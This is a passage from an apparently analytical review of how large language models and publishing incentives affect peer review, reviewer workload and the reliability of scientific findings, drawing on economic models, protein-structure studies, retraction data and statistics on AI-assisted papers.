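In this model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor does not. The editor can see a paper's scope, or how much it attempts (the number of experiments, for instance), and announces in advance how deeply papers of each scope will be reviewed. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect each hour of reviewing to confirm more scientific value. The editor tries to maximise verified knowledge, the scientific contribution that reviewers confirm.

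A deeper review confirms more of a researcher's contribution, so everyone wants one, and weak researchers are tempted to pass themselves off as strong ones. The editor can discourage this by reserving deep reviews for papers that are expensive to produce. A weak researcher is not tempted as long as

gain from the deeper review ≤ extra cost of the larger paper

Suppose the deeper review is worth 3 to a weak researcher and each additional experiment costs 1. Requiring three more experiments is enough to deter that researcher from seeking it. If AI cuts the cost of an experiment to 0.1, the editor has to require thirty, and reviewers have to check them all. Achim proves that as the cost falls, keeping the same gap between the two kinds of review eventually takes more reviewer time than any fixed budget allows.

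The editor can instead narrow the gap by giving strong papers a shallower review than they deserve and weak papers a deeper one, but this takes reviewers' time away from the papers where it would establish the most.

Once papers become easy enough to write, further reductions in effort cannot increase the verified knowledge that even the best editor gets from the same reviewer hours, and can reduce it. Past that point, the only temptation that still matters is weak researchers' temptation to imitate strong ones, which grows as writing gets easier. Any review policy that resists this temptation next year would also have worked this year, when imitation was harder, so next year's editor can do no better than this year's.

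Reviewers then notice that an hour of their time achieves less, and volunteer fewer hours. If 1% more reviewer time would produce 0.5% more verified knowledge, and the burden of reviewing is quadratic in hours (a standard assumption), this reduction in hours turns a 3% loss of verified knowledge into a 4% loss. The decline levels off if the editor ends up treating all papers alike. Under other assumptions about which papers take longest to check, it continues indefinitely.

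The result reverses if the editor can see quality directly, because researchers can't imitate one another. As papers become easier to produce, more worthwhile projects become feasible, and verified knowledge and reviewer time both rise or at least hold steady. Both cases have the same number of researchers, so the bottleneck in this model comes from hidden information and would arise even without a flood of submissions. An early sign of quality that authors can't fake therefore becomes more valuable as papers become easier to produce.

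The theorem gives the direction of the effect beyond some threshold, but it doesn't determine where that threshold is or whether science has reached it. It also assumes that producing papers gets easier while checking them does not. Achim shows that better checking tools would raise verified knowledge, so the outcome depends on whether checking or production improves faster.

A less obvious assumption is that authors want scrutiny. This is plausible for an ambitious scientist who wants a finding established, but less so for a researcher whose job depends on the number of papers they publish, who would probably prefer a hurried reviewer. Weak researchers of that kind would avoid deep review, and the editor would face a different problem.

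### Correct papers with little to say

Automated checks can help editors detect only some kinds of low-quality papers. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers, which contain errors or invented results, from marginal papers, which are correct but unimportant. Software that runs code, checks figures for consistency or verifies proofs can remove many flawed papers, but marginal papers pass these checks because they contain no errors.

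They treat human review as a queue. If reviewers can handle *μ* papers a year and *M* papers a year reach them, the average time in review is

1 ÷ (*μ* − *M*) years

The wait rises steeply as *M* approaches *μ*. The following invented example uses their formula for a journal whose reviewers can handle 100 papers a year:

| Papers reaching reviewers each year | Genuine | Flawed | Marginal | Total | Average wait |
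|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI screening | 50 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 5 weeks |
| AI removes 80% of flawed papers | 50 | 4 | 20 | 74 | 2 weeks |
| Marginal papers then double | 50 | 4 | 40 | 94 | 9 weeks |

Authors wait longer than before even though the screening works as intended. AI can also take over some of the reviewers' routine checks, which would raise their capacity above 100. Delays grow only if new submissions outpace the combined gains from screening and AI checks.

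A tool that could recognise unimportant papers would help more. The journal in the bottom row receives 40 marginal papers and 20 flawed ones, so an extra percentage point of detection removes twice as many marginal papers as flawed ones. However, judging importance is harder than checking a calculation, and if the tool wrongly rejected some original papers, part of the reduction in the queue would come from losing them.

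Long waits also drive away the least able honest authors first, because they gain least from the journal's endorsement. The average ability of the remaining honest authors then rises even as the total amount of good work falls, so an editor who tracks only average quality could think things were improving.

Bichler and Gopal also describe a credibility trap. A journal's endorsement is valuable only if most of the papers it endorses are good. That requires good authors to submit, and they will submit only if the endorsement is valuable. In their numerical example, 97% of honest authors submit when the number of low-value submissions is 10% of the number of honest authors, and 73% submit when it is 40%. When it reaches about 68%, the share of honest authors who submit drops abruptly from 29% to zero. Reducing the number of low-value submissions afterwards would not necessarily bring anyone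 back.

The example is pessimistic because its reviewers accept marginal papers as readily as genuine ones. If reviewers never accepted a bad paper, the journal could still have long delays, but there would be no trap. Real reviewers reject many weak papers, so the threshold in the example is not a forecast.

### Could authors volunteer to ease the load?

*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) models a system in which authors can choose to enter a lottery that rejects some papers at random before review. Fewer papers then reach the reviewers, who judge the rest more accurately.

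In this model, authors care about both publishing and the quality of what they read. If they cared only about publishing, they would have little reason to enter. In equilibrium, authors with weaker papers enter because they risk little, while those with stronger papers stay out, and fewer enter than would be best for science. When authors' concern for their own publications makes up nine tenths of their motivation, volunteering achieves almost none of the possible gain in quality, compared with more than 80% when it makes up one tenth.

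The benefit depends heavily on how quickly reviewing improves when the load falls. Tang and colleagues assume that

review noise = baseline noise × (share of papers that reach reviewers)^*β*

and mostly set *β* at 8. If every author entered a lottery that rejected 10% of papers, noise would fall to 0.9⁸ of its old level, a drop of 57%. That seems a lot to expect from reviewing nine papers instead of ten. With *β* at 1, noise would fall by 10%. They find that the spread of scores at a large machine-learning conference is consistent with their formula, but they also say that precise calibration is difficult with the limited data available.

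Their estimates of the harm from noisier reviewing do not depend on *β*. In the model, a moderate increase in noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 14%, and doubling the noise lowers it by 22%. They use the lottery as a thought experiment about cooperation and do not recommend it as a policy.

### Readers who run out of time

Papers also need readers after publication, or as preprints if they are never published. *AI-Augmented Research: Free to Write, Costly to Read* (Kuhle, 2026) models how readers decide which papers to believe. This model comes closest to addressing whether findings are true.

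Each author has a reputation, defined as the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or check it and use it only if it is right. Checking is worthwhile when the author's reputation is intermediate, because readers do better to ignore authors who are almost always wrong and trust those who are almost always right.

When writing takes less effort, authors write more papers while readers have the same number of hours. Each hour becomes more valuable, so readers give up more to check a paper even though the check takes as long as before. The middle group then shrinks from both sides. The table uses the settings from one of Kuhle's examples, in which a false result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. The last column is not in the paper but follows from its equations.

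| Effective cost of a check (value of a correct result = 1) | Readers ignore authors who are right less than | Readers trust authors who are right at least | Share of papers in use that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% of the time | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% of the time | 95% of the time | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% of the time | 75% of the time | 8% |
| 0.67 (writing is free) | 67% of the time | 67% of the time | 17% |

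In the bottom row, readers check almost no papers and trust any author with a good enough reputation. One in six of the papers they rely on is wrong, although no author has become less careful. The exact figures depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that checks never fail and that authors are spread evenly across all levels of reputation.

If AI reduces the time needed for a check by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort of writing, readers instead check a wider range of authors, including unknown ones. This condition resembles the one for careful laboratories in the arithmetic of drafting time.

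Readers with too many papers might ask an AI to summarise them. Kuhle considers a yes-or-no question on which each careful paper independently has an 80% chance of being right. If there are many such papers, the majority is almost certainly right. Now suppose that some authors adopt the same AI's answer, and that this answer is wrong. Once these authors write more than 37.5% of the papers, their papers and the careful papers that are wrong form a majority, and the summary repeats the AI's mistake to everyone who asks.

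AI reviewers could make this worse by favouring papers that agree with them. If an AI reviewer accepted only half of the papers that contradicted its own answer, the 37.5% threshold would fall to about 17%. If it accepted fewer than a quarter, its answer would prevail even if nobody had written a paper with AI. A summary that also drew on unreviewed preprints would raise the threshold back to 37.5%. These thresholds assume that the copied papers all make the same mistake. It would be harder for a single error to prevail if researchers used different models or checked a model's answers.

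### Where the models disagree

The models differ on who benefits when reviewing comes under strain. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, noisier decisions improve the odds for authors with borderline papers. In Kuhle's, authors without a reputation lose their readers. The results differ because Bergstrom and Gross assume that busy reviewers still read every paper they receive, only less accurately, while Kuhle assumes that busy readers save time by looking at the author's name.

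Some evidence supports the second habit. In an experiment Kuhle cites, referees judged the same paper with different names on it. When they saw only the name of a Nobel laureate who had co-written it, 23% recommended rejection. That share rose to 65% among those who saw only the junior author's name, and it was 48% among those who saw no name. Overload may therefore help unknown authors at journals that hide names from reviewers and hurt them at journals that do not.

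All five models predict better outcomes if checking takes less effort or becomes more accurate. Outcomes will therefore probably differ between fields, since Lean already checks formal proofs quickly, while a claim about patients may need a new trial. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 26.8% higher in January to August 2026 than a year earlier. The models' predictions depend just as much on the speed of checking, but nobody has a comparable figure for it.

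None of the five models measures how many published findings are false, and most are about how to allocate attention. In several, "quality" is a single number that does not separate truth from importance. A paper can be marginal without being unreliable, so a longer review queue threatens reliability only if overworked reviewers miss more errors in other papers. In Achim's model, verified knowledge could fall because reviewers confirm fewer true findings, even if the share of findings that are false does not rise.

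The models also leave out most of the link between weak reviewing and careless research. Bergstrom and Gross take the quality of each manuscript as given, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In Kuhle's model, authors are right equally often whether they write one paper or fifty. Bichler and Gopal let authors choose how much effort to put into substance, but honest authors in their model never publish anything false.

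In the trials with planted errors, reviewers caught a quarter to a third of the errors. If they stopped catching any, the number of published errors would rise by between a third and a half, assuming that the errors they catch now are never published. This is a rough limit on the direct damage. The indirect damage could be larger, because authors who expect a careful reader have a reason to check their work before submitting it. The trials do not show how much of that checking would stop if authors no longer expected one.

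## What changed when researchers were paid or pressed to publish more

Simulations such as Smaldino and McElreath's assume that rewards for publishing more, or sooner, favour less careful work. Researchers can test this assumption without evidence about LLMs, because governments and universities changed these rewards many times before LLMs existed. Measuring care is harder, because citations depend on how interesting a paper is as well as how sound it is, and journals retract very few papers, mostly for misconduct. Structural biology is unusual in that each result comes with quality scores that can be compared across projects.

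### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at protein crystals and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Most journals require them to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) combined three of the scores attached to each entry into one index. The first, resolution, measures how fine a detail the X-ray data capture, in angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 angstroms researchers can make out individual atoms, while above 4 the positions of individual atoms are meaningless. The second, R-free, measures how badly the model fits the tenth or so of the data that the team set aside while building it. It is 0 for a perfect fit and about 0.63 for atoms placed at random. The third is the percentage of the protein's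 building blocks that sit at implausible angles in the model, which usually means an error.

They studied 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They could not observe how much a team worried about rivals, so they counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited a near-identical structure by the time the first team's became public. To estimate each structure's importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts available beforehand, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it. As expected, important proteins attracted more rivals, with those at the 90th percentile of predicted citations in a race about 10% of the time, compared with about 6% at the 10th percentile.

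Teams finished the more important structures about two and a half months sooner, counting from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, but those structures scored 0.7 standard deviations worse. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Comparing projects led by the same scientist reduced it to about 0.5 standard deviations. As a stronger test, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they lose less if a rival publishes first. On the least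 important proteins, both kinds of team did about equally good work. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of importance, quality fell in both groups, but by 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein prefer this figure as their estimate of the effect of competition, and regard it as conservative because the consortia may feel some competition too.

Hill and Stein also found that structures that ended up in a race took about five months less than others but scored almost the same on quality, which fits less well with their other results. They attribute this to measurement, since a recorded race is a poor guide to how much competition a team expected. When they used a protein's human origin as a stand-in for expected competition, the loss of quality reappeared. That method assumes that human proteins score differently from others only because more teams want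 to solve them.

Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those asked to imagine that another team was very probably working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those asked to imagine they were probably alone. They planned only about 3% fewer checks overall, but 5% to 10% fewer repeats of key experiments or extra experiments. Among 8,237 researchers across ten fields, the estimated effect on checks was also negative in nearly every field. The answers were hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the people invited responded.

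Later teams improved rushed structures enough to close about three quarters of the quality gap, but a better structure usually requires a new experiment, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear. Hill and Stein estimated the cost by multiplying the number of repeat deposits since 1971 by the cost of solving a structure. The total is $1.5 billion for 18,963 repeats at $80,000 each, and $8.8 billion for 54,816 repeats at $160,000 each. The higher count includes every repeat, whether or not it improved on the original, so the lower total is probably closer to the cost of fixing rushed work. Neither total subtracts the benefit of having the first structure sooner.

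Both kinds of incentive discourage slow work, but these races reward finishing first, while a productivity incentive rewards publishing more papers. A structure with poor resolution is also less useful but not necessarily false, and readers can look up its score. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures fall short of the resolution recommended for drug design, though biologists may still be able to learn from them what the protein does. The study is therefore better evidence that haste lowers quality than that haste produces false findings.

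### Cash for papers in *Science*

Some governments have paid scientists directly for papers. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared submissions to the journal *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009. Eleven of those countries introduced new rewards for publishing during that period. Cash bonuses were about 7.5% of salary in Turkey and could reach 50% or more at some Chinese institutes.

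The table shows the estimated change after each kind of reward, adjusted for research spending and worldwide trends. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors that Franzoni and colleagues report.

| New reward | Countries | Submissions to *Science* | Papers published in *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% (−46% to +78%) |
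| Funding for the institution | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% (−6% to +56%) |
| Salary or promotion | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% (+11% to +63%) |

After countries introduced cash bonuses, researchers there sent *Science* many more papers, and the share it accepted fell by about a third. Bergstrom and Gross's model predicts a similar pattern, because a larger reward persuades authors with a lower chance of acceptance to submit. The fall in acceptance was no longer statistically significant once Franzoni and colleagues adjusted for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors.

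The confidence intervals are too wide to conclude that career rewards produce good papers and cash does not, since the interval for cash includes the estimate for career rewards. Only two countries changed their career rules, and one of the three that introduced cash did so in 2008, near the end of the data.

One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) objected in a comment that a deeper pressure to publish might explain both the bonuses and the submissions. Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test for causality. They also lacked data on individuals, so they could not tell whether more scientists were submitting or the same ones were submitting more often.

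The study supports the view that cash rewards add to editors' workload, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the extra papers were correct. *Science* accepted 7% of submissions over the decade, and many of the papers it rejected were presumably sound but less exciting.

### Australia's funding formula

Governments can also reward universities for papers, and the universities can pass the pressure on to researchers. In the mid-1990s Australia began distributing some research funds by a formula that counted publications alongside research income and graduate students. According to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, researchers quickly calculated that each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061. Many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it (Butler, 2003).

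Australia became the standard example of what goes wrong when funders count papers. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) found that the country's share of papers in a major citation index had risen by 25% in a decade. Its ranking for citation impact among 11 wealthy countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler concluded that evaluation by publication counts had encouraged researchers to write more papers with less impact.

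The fall in the rankings came before the funding formula, which is a problem for this account. But Butler blames a growing culture of evaluation, not only the formula, and she compared two universities that had adopted different ways of managing research in the late 1980s.

A reanalysis with longer time series reached the opposite conclusion. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) report that Australia improved both its share of world output and the quality of its research after introducing performance-based funding. They add that any effect such funding has on quality is positive. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives* rejects another group's claim that Norway's funding model, which takes some account of quality, worked better than Australia's.

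The reanalysis covers more years, which makes it more persuasive about what happened to Australian research. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because data from one country cannot show what would have happened under a different funding formula.

Even a real fall in average impact would not have meant that Australia was producing a smaller amount of good science. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers with ten citations each, and a new reward leads its researchers to write 25 more with five citations each. The average falls from ten to nine, while total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,125. The reward would have added weaker papers without displacing any good ones, although reviewers and readers would have 25 more papers to deal with. Neither side in the Australian dispute measured how many of the papers were wrong.

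### Retractions and prolific authors

If pressure to publish leads to misconduct, researchers under more pressure should have more retracted papers. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 others from the same issues of the same journals. This controls for many things that affect retraction, such as the field and the journal's policies. They classified the authors' countries by Franzoni and colleagues' three kinds of reward.

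Papers from countries that paid researchers cash for publishing were more likely to be retracted. The link was statistically significant when Fanelli and colleagues assigned papers to countries mainly by the last author, usually the senior one, but not when they used the first author. Papers from countries that tied careers or institutional funding to publications, the rewards most scientists mean when they complain about pressure to publish, were no more likely to be retracted, and in some analyses less likely.

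Individual authors who published a lot and were often cited were less likely than others to have written a retracted paper. Highly cited authors were also more likely to have corrected a paper, which Fanelli and colleagues treat as a sign of integrity because corrections are voluntary. This is evidence against the view that prolific scientists are mostly careless.

However, this comparison is of the risk per paper. An author with 100 papers and half the risk per paper of an author with 10 would still have five times as many retractions on average. Authors with several retractions did tend to be among the most productive, though they published in mediocre journals. This would be expected if fabrication saves time, but there are few such authors.

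Output is also a poor measure of pressure. A professor with a large team may publish constantly without fearing for their job, while a postdoctoral researcher with three papers may urgently need another. Papers by early-career researchers were more likely to be retracted, but inexperience could explain that as well as pressure, and the effect of career stage did not vary with how much or how well the researchers had published. Fanelli and colleagues add that productive scientists may work at institutions that take integrity more seriously. The countries that pay researchers cash to publish also differ from the rest in policy and academic culture, and there are too few of them to separate the effects of cash, policy and culture.

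Retractions depend on somebody noticing a problem and a journal acting on it. Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* by starting from 8,138 *PLoS ONE* papers whose images three members of the team had individually inspected for an earlier study. The inspectors had found problematic duplicated images in 346 papers, about 4%. In 83 of these, the same picture simply appeared twice, probably by accident, and in the others somebody had moved, rotated or altered it.

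Of the problems in this data, the simple duplications are closest to the carelessness in the simulations. They were unrelated to nearly every characteristic tested, including the authors' publication rates and the rewards in their countries. The duplications with signs of manipulation did vary with several characteristics of authors and countries. A sample of 83 papers is small, and duplicating an image by mistake is only one kind of carelessness, but the result for simple duplications is evidence against a strong link between publishing a lot and making mistakes.

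### What researchers admit to

Some practices that weaken research break no formal rule and never lead to a retraction, so researchers have to survey scientists to measure them. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports results from the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. In the survey, 6,813 academics rated how often they had engaged in 11 questionable practices over the previous three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). About 51% rated at least one practice 5 or higher.

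The most common practice was failing to submit sound negative results for publication, at 17.5%, which helps make published findings less reliable than the full set of studies behind them. Saying too little about a study's flaws was second, at 17%. Other practices, such as poor supervision of junior colleagues (15%), affect reliability less directly, so the 51% is not the share of scientists producing unreliable work.

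Respondents who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to report frequently engaging in a questionable practice. The odds rose by 22% for each standard deviation of pressure, after adjusting for rank, field and other influences. That would raise a 50% probability to 55%. The association is modest, and the direction of causation is uncertain. People who are uneasy about cutting corners may report more pressure because it explains their behaviour. Postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors felt the most pressure, but PhD candidates and other junior researchers had the highest odds of questionable practices.

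For fabrication and falsification, the survey used a method in which chance partly determines the answer, so that no single reply can incriminate anyone. About 4% admitted to each. Respondents who thought reviewers were more likely to detect bad practice were less likely to admit to misconduct, with odds about 38% lower for each standard deviation increase in that perceived likelihood. This is relevant because models of peer review mostly leave out the care that authors take because they expect a competent reader, though the survey cannot establish that the expectation causes the care.

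Admission rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) found that only 0.2% to 0.3% of respondents admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Dutch rate was more than ten times as high, and a difference in honesty seems unlikely to explain that gap. Only 21% responded to the Dutch survey at the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a response rate. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) adds that surveys often confuse how many researchers have used a questionable practice with how often they use it. Its survey of 4,709 researchers in five countries found that involvement was widespread but not systematic. The share of papers affected could therefore be much smaller than the share of scientists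 who admit to such practices.

### Where the premise holds

When researchers are rewarded for publishing, they submit more papers or finish sooner. The evidence that their work becomes worse is strongest where several teams pursue the same well-defined goal and the first to finish gets most of the credit. Cash bonuses are the next most worrying case, but the evidence comes from three countries that differ from others in many ways. The evidence is weakest for the most common productivity incentive, in which papers count towards a job or a promotion. For that incentive, the Dutch survey found a modest link with questionable practices, while the retraction data, if anything, suggest the opposite.

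Custom can limit the pressure for a while. In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein could usually expect rivals to leave it alone to solve the structure. Hill and Stein report that this custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and that structural biologists are now secretive about what they are working on. Even so, scientists in their survey who expected a rival planned to work much faster but to skip few checks, which does not resemble the collapse in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

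That simulation describes a decline over many generations of honest laboratories, too slow for any of these studies to detect. A real laboratory that ran many small studies and published the positive ones would not expect retractions, and it might look productive and respectable in Fanelli and colleagues' data. To detect the effect, researchers would need to compare how often findings replicate before and after a change in rewards, ideally at universities that changed their rules at different times. None of these studies did that, so for ordinary career rewards the premise remains plausible but largely untested.

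## Statistical studies of papers written with AI

Cash bonuses and funding formulas raised the reward for each paper. Since late 2022, LLMs have reduced the work each paper takes, without any comparable change in how universities hire and promote. Researchers have since measured the increase in papers, estimated which ones AI helped to write, and compared how journals and reviewers received them.

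### More submissions and more rejections

Elsevier's journals received about 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Springer Nature reported that its submissions grew by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. Achim takes both figures from the companies' own reports and contrasts them with an estimate that the number of scientific publications grew by 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Elsevier's parent company, RELX (2026), reported that submissions rose again in the first half of 2026, by over 20%. Submissions to the open-access publisher MDPI grew more slowly, by 12% in 2025 to just over 669,000, according to *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026).

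These totals count submissions, so a manuscript that three journals reject before a fourth accepts it can count four times. Authors who resubmit more often therefore raise the totals without writing more. Preprint servers are a better guide because authors normally post a paper once. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions thus grew by about 10% a year for eight years, then by about 40% a year for two. Boboris credits AI tools with part of the increase. On 1 October arXiv tightened its limits on how often each person can submit, but it still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

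Editors have turned away most of the extra journal submissions. Elsevier published 795,000 articles in 2025, about one for every five submissions, according to *Advancing human progress together*. In the first half of 2026, submissions rose by over 20% and the number of articles it published rose by 7%, which RELX describes as its long-term average.

Dahl (2026), who manages ScholarOne, a system journals use to handle manuscripts, reports a similar pattern there. Between 2022 and 2025, decisions on submissions grew by 43%. Desk rejections, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to reviewers, grew by 72%, from 1.69 for every acceptance to 2.49. Acceptances must therefore have grown by only about 17%. Dahl treats desk rejections as a reasonable proxy for quality. But an editor who received many more submissions and had no more reviewers would have to desk-reject more papers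 even if their average quality had not changed.

ScholarOne's journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 papers a quarter, compared with 20% at those receiving more than 1,500. Dahl points out that this could mean researchers in expanding fields are finding accessible journals, or that authors are sending low-effort AI papers to the journals least able to screen them. Part of the contrast may also be a statistical artefact, because some of the smallest journals may have had an unusually bad 2025 and would have recovered anyway.

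Moderators who read the papers are better able to judge their quality. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025 after an influx of papers that sounded technical but had little substance. Its moderators also became stricter, so the rejection rate overstates how much the submissions themselves changed.

### Reviewers who decline

Researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to Silverchair's 2026 report on eight years of records from ScholarOne, which it owns. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises the findings. Silverchair also found that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, nearly twice as many as in 2018. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer.

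It would be easy to conclude that researchers are abandoning peer review, but the total amount of reviewing has probably not fallen. The number of invitations more than doubled while the share accepted halved, so researchers agreed to about as many reviews as before, or slightly more. The pool of reviewers also grew by 54%. Together these figures suggest that the average person in the pool now agrees to about a third fewer reviews. (This is rough, because the figures do not all cover the same years.)

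The decline also began long before LLMs, so AI tools cannot explain most of it. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. AI tools have added submissions when the supply of reviews was already flat, which helps to explain why editors reject so many papers without review.

### How researchers detect AI writing

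These totals don't show which papers AI helped to write. Researchers usually infer AI use from vocabulary, because LLMs use some words much more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts that people wrote and in 5% of abstracts that an LLM rewrote. If it appears in 2% of this year's abstracts, an LLM probably helped with about a quarter of them, since (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.25. Real estimates combine many words in a similar way.

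*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2026) cites estimates that LLMs helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts and up to 35% of computer science abstracts. The estimates come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, so current shares are probably higher.

*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines the full text of more than two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries, and from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from other countries. Hardly anyone wrote papers with an LLM in 2021, so the 2021 figures must be mostly false positives. The later estimates may be a few percentage points too high for the same reason.

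An error of a few percentage points matters little when describing a whole literature, but it matters more when deciding which authors use AI. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts written without AI, an author who wrote ten abstracts unaided has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Detectors can also miss AI use, because an author who heavily edits an LLM's draft may leave no trace of it in the vocabulary.

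### Two million preprints

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how authors' output changed after they began using AI. The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To build a detector of AI-written text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first preprint whose abstract scored above a threshold on this detector.

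They then compared how many preprints adopters posted before and after that point with the numbers for similar non-adopters. Each author served partly as their own baseline, so stable differences between people, such as laboratory size or teaching load, should not affect the result. They left out core AI research fields, which were growing quickly for other reasons.

| Server | Preprints | Rise in output, all adopters | Authors with Asian names working in Asia | Authors with Caucasian names working in English-speaking countries |
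|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computer science) | 1.2 million | 36% | 43% | 24% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 221,000 | 53% | 89% | between 24% and 46% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 676,000 | 60% | 89% | 46% |

Names and workplaces are only a rough guide to a person's first language, but the pattern is what one would expect if the tools mainly save time on writing in English.

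Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch reading ease score, which is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A lower score means harder text. An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 34, and one with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores 12. The researchers reversed the sign so that higher numbers meant more complex writing. Their proxy for quality was whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

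More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of peer-reviewed publication among preprints without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among preprints with them. The same reversal appeared for syllables per word, participial clauses and promotional language. Signalling theory predicts that polish should become uninformative once it is easy to produce, but in the preprints with signs of AI use, more polished writing was associated with a slightly lower chance of publication.

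The measure of quality is biased against recent preprints. Papers often take nine months or more to get from submission to publication, so a sound preprint posted in January 2024 would usually have counted as a failure in June. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month of posting and the field. They also repeated the analysis on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. All were reviewed on the same schedule, so slow publication could not distort the comparison. They found the same reversal using the scores in about 28,000 referee reports.

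Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average, so an assisted abstract's complexity partly reflects how much of it the LLM wrote. The heaviest users may be less careful, or they may be researchers whose papers were already less likely to be accepted, such as newcomers at less prestigious institutions. Reviewers may also recognise LLM prose and mark it down regardless of the research. Any of these explanations supports the narrower conclusion that reviewers can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of care.

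Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024. They note that reasoning models and tools that do their own literature research came later, and they expect later effects to be much larger than those they measured. The tools they studied mostly improved or drafted text. An agent that writes the code, runs the analysis and drafts the paper could save far more time, and the share of low-quality papers could rise or fall.

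### Articles that passed peer review

Anyone can post a preprint, so an increase in preprints might consist of papers that no journal would take. Filimonovic and colleagues instead counted peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and the other social sciences, published from 2019 to 2025 by a panel of 107,418 researchers. They classified researchers as users of AI writing tools if words typical of LLMs became more common in their titles and abstracts than before ChatGPT's release. They matched these researchers with others who had similar records before then.

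The AI-assisted authors published about 19% more articles than the matched authors in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. With other ways of classifying authors, the 2025 estimate ranged from about 52% to 88%.

Filimonovic and colleagues examined where the extra articles were published, using a journal ranking that weights citations by the prestige of the journals they come from. The average ranking of an author's articles did not change significantly in 2023, and rose by about 1% in 2024 and 2025. This rise was less consistent across their alternative analyses than the rise in output. The ranking of an author's best-placed article of the year improved by 5%, while that of the worst-placed fell by 3%.

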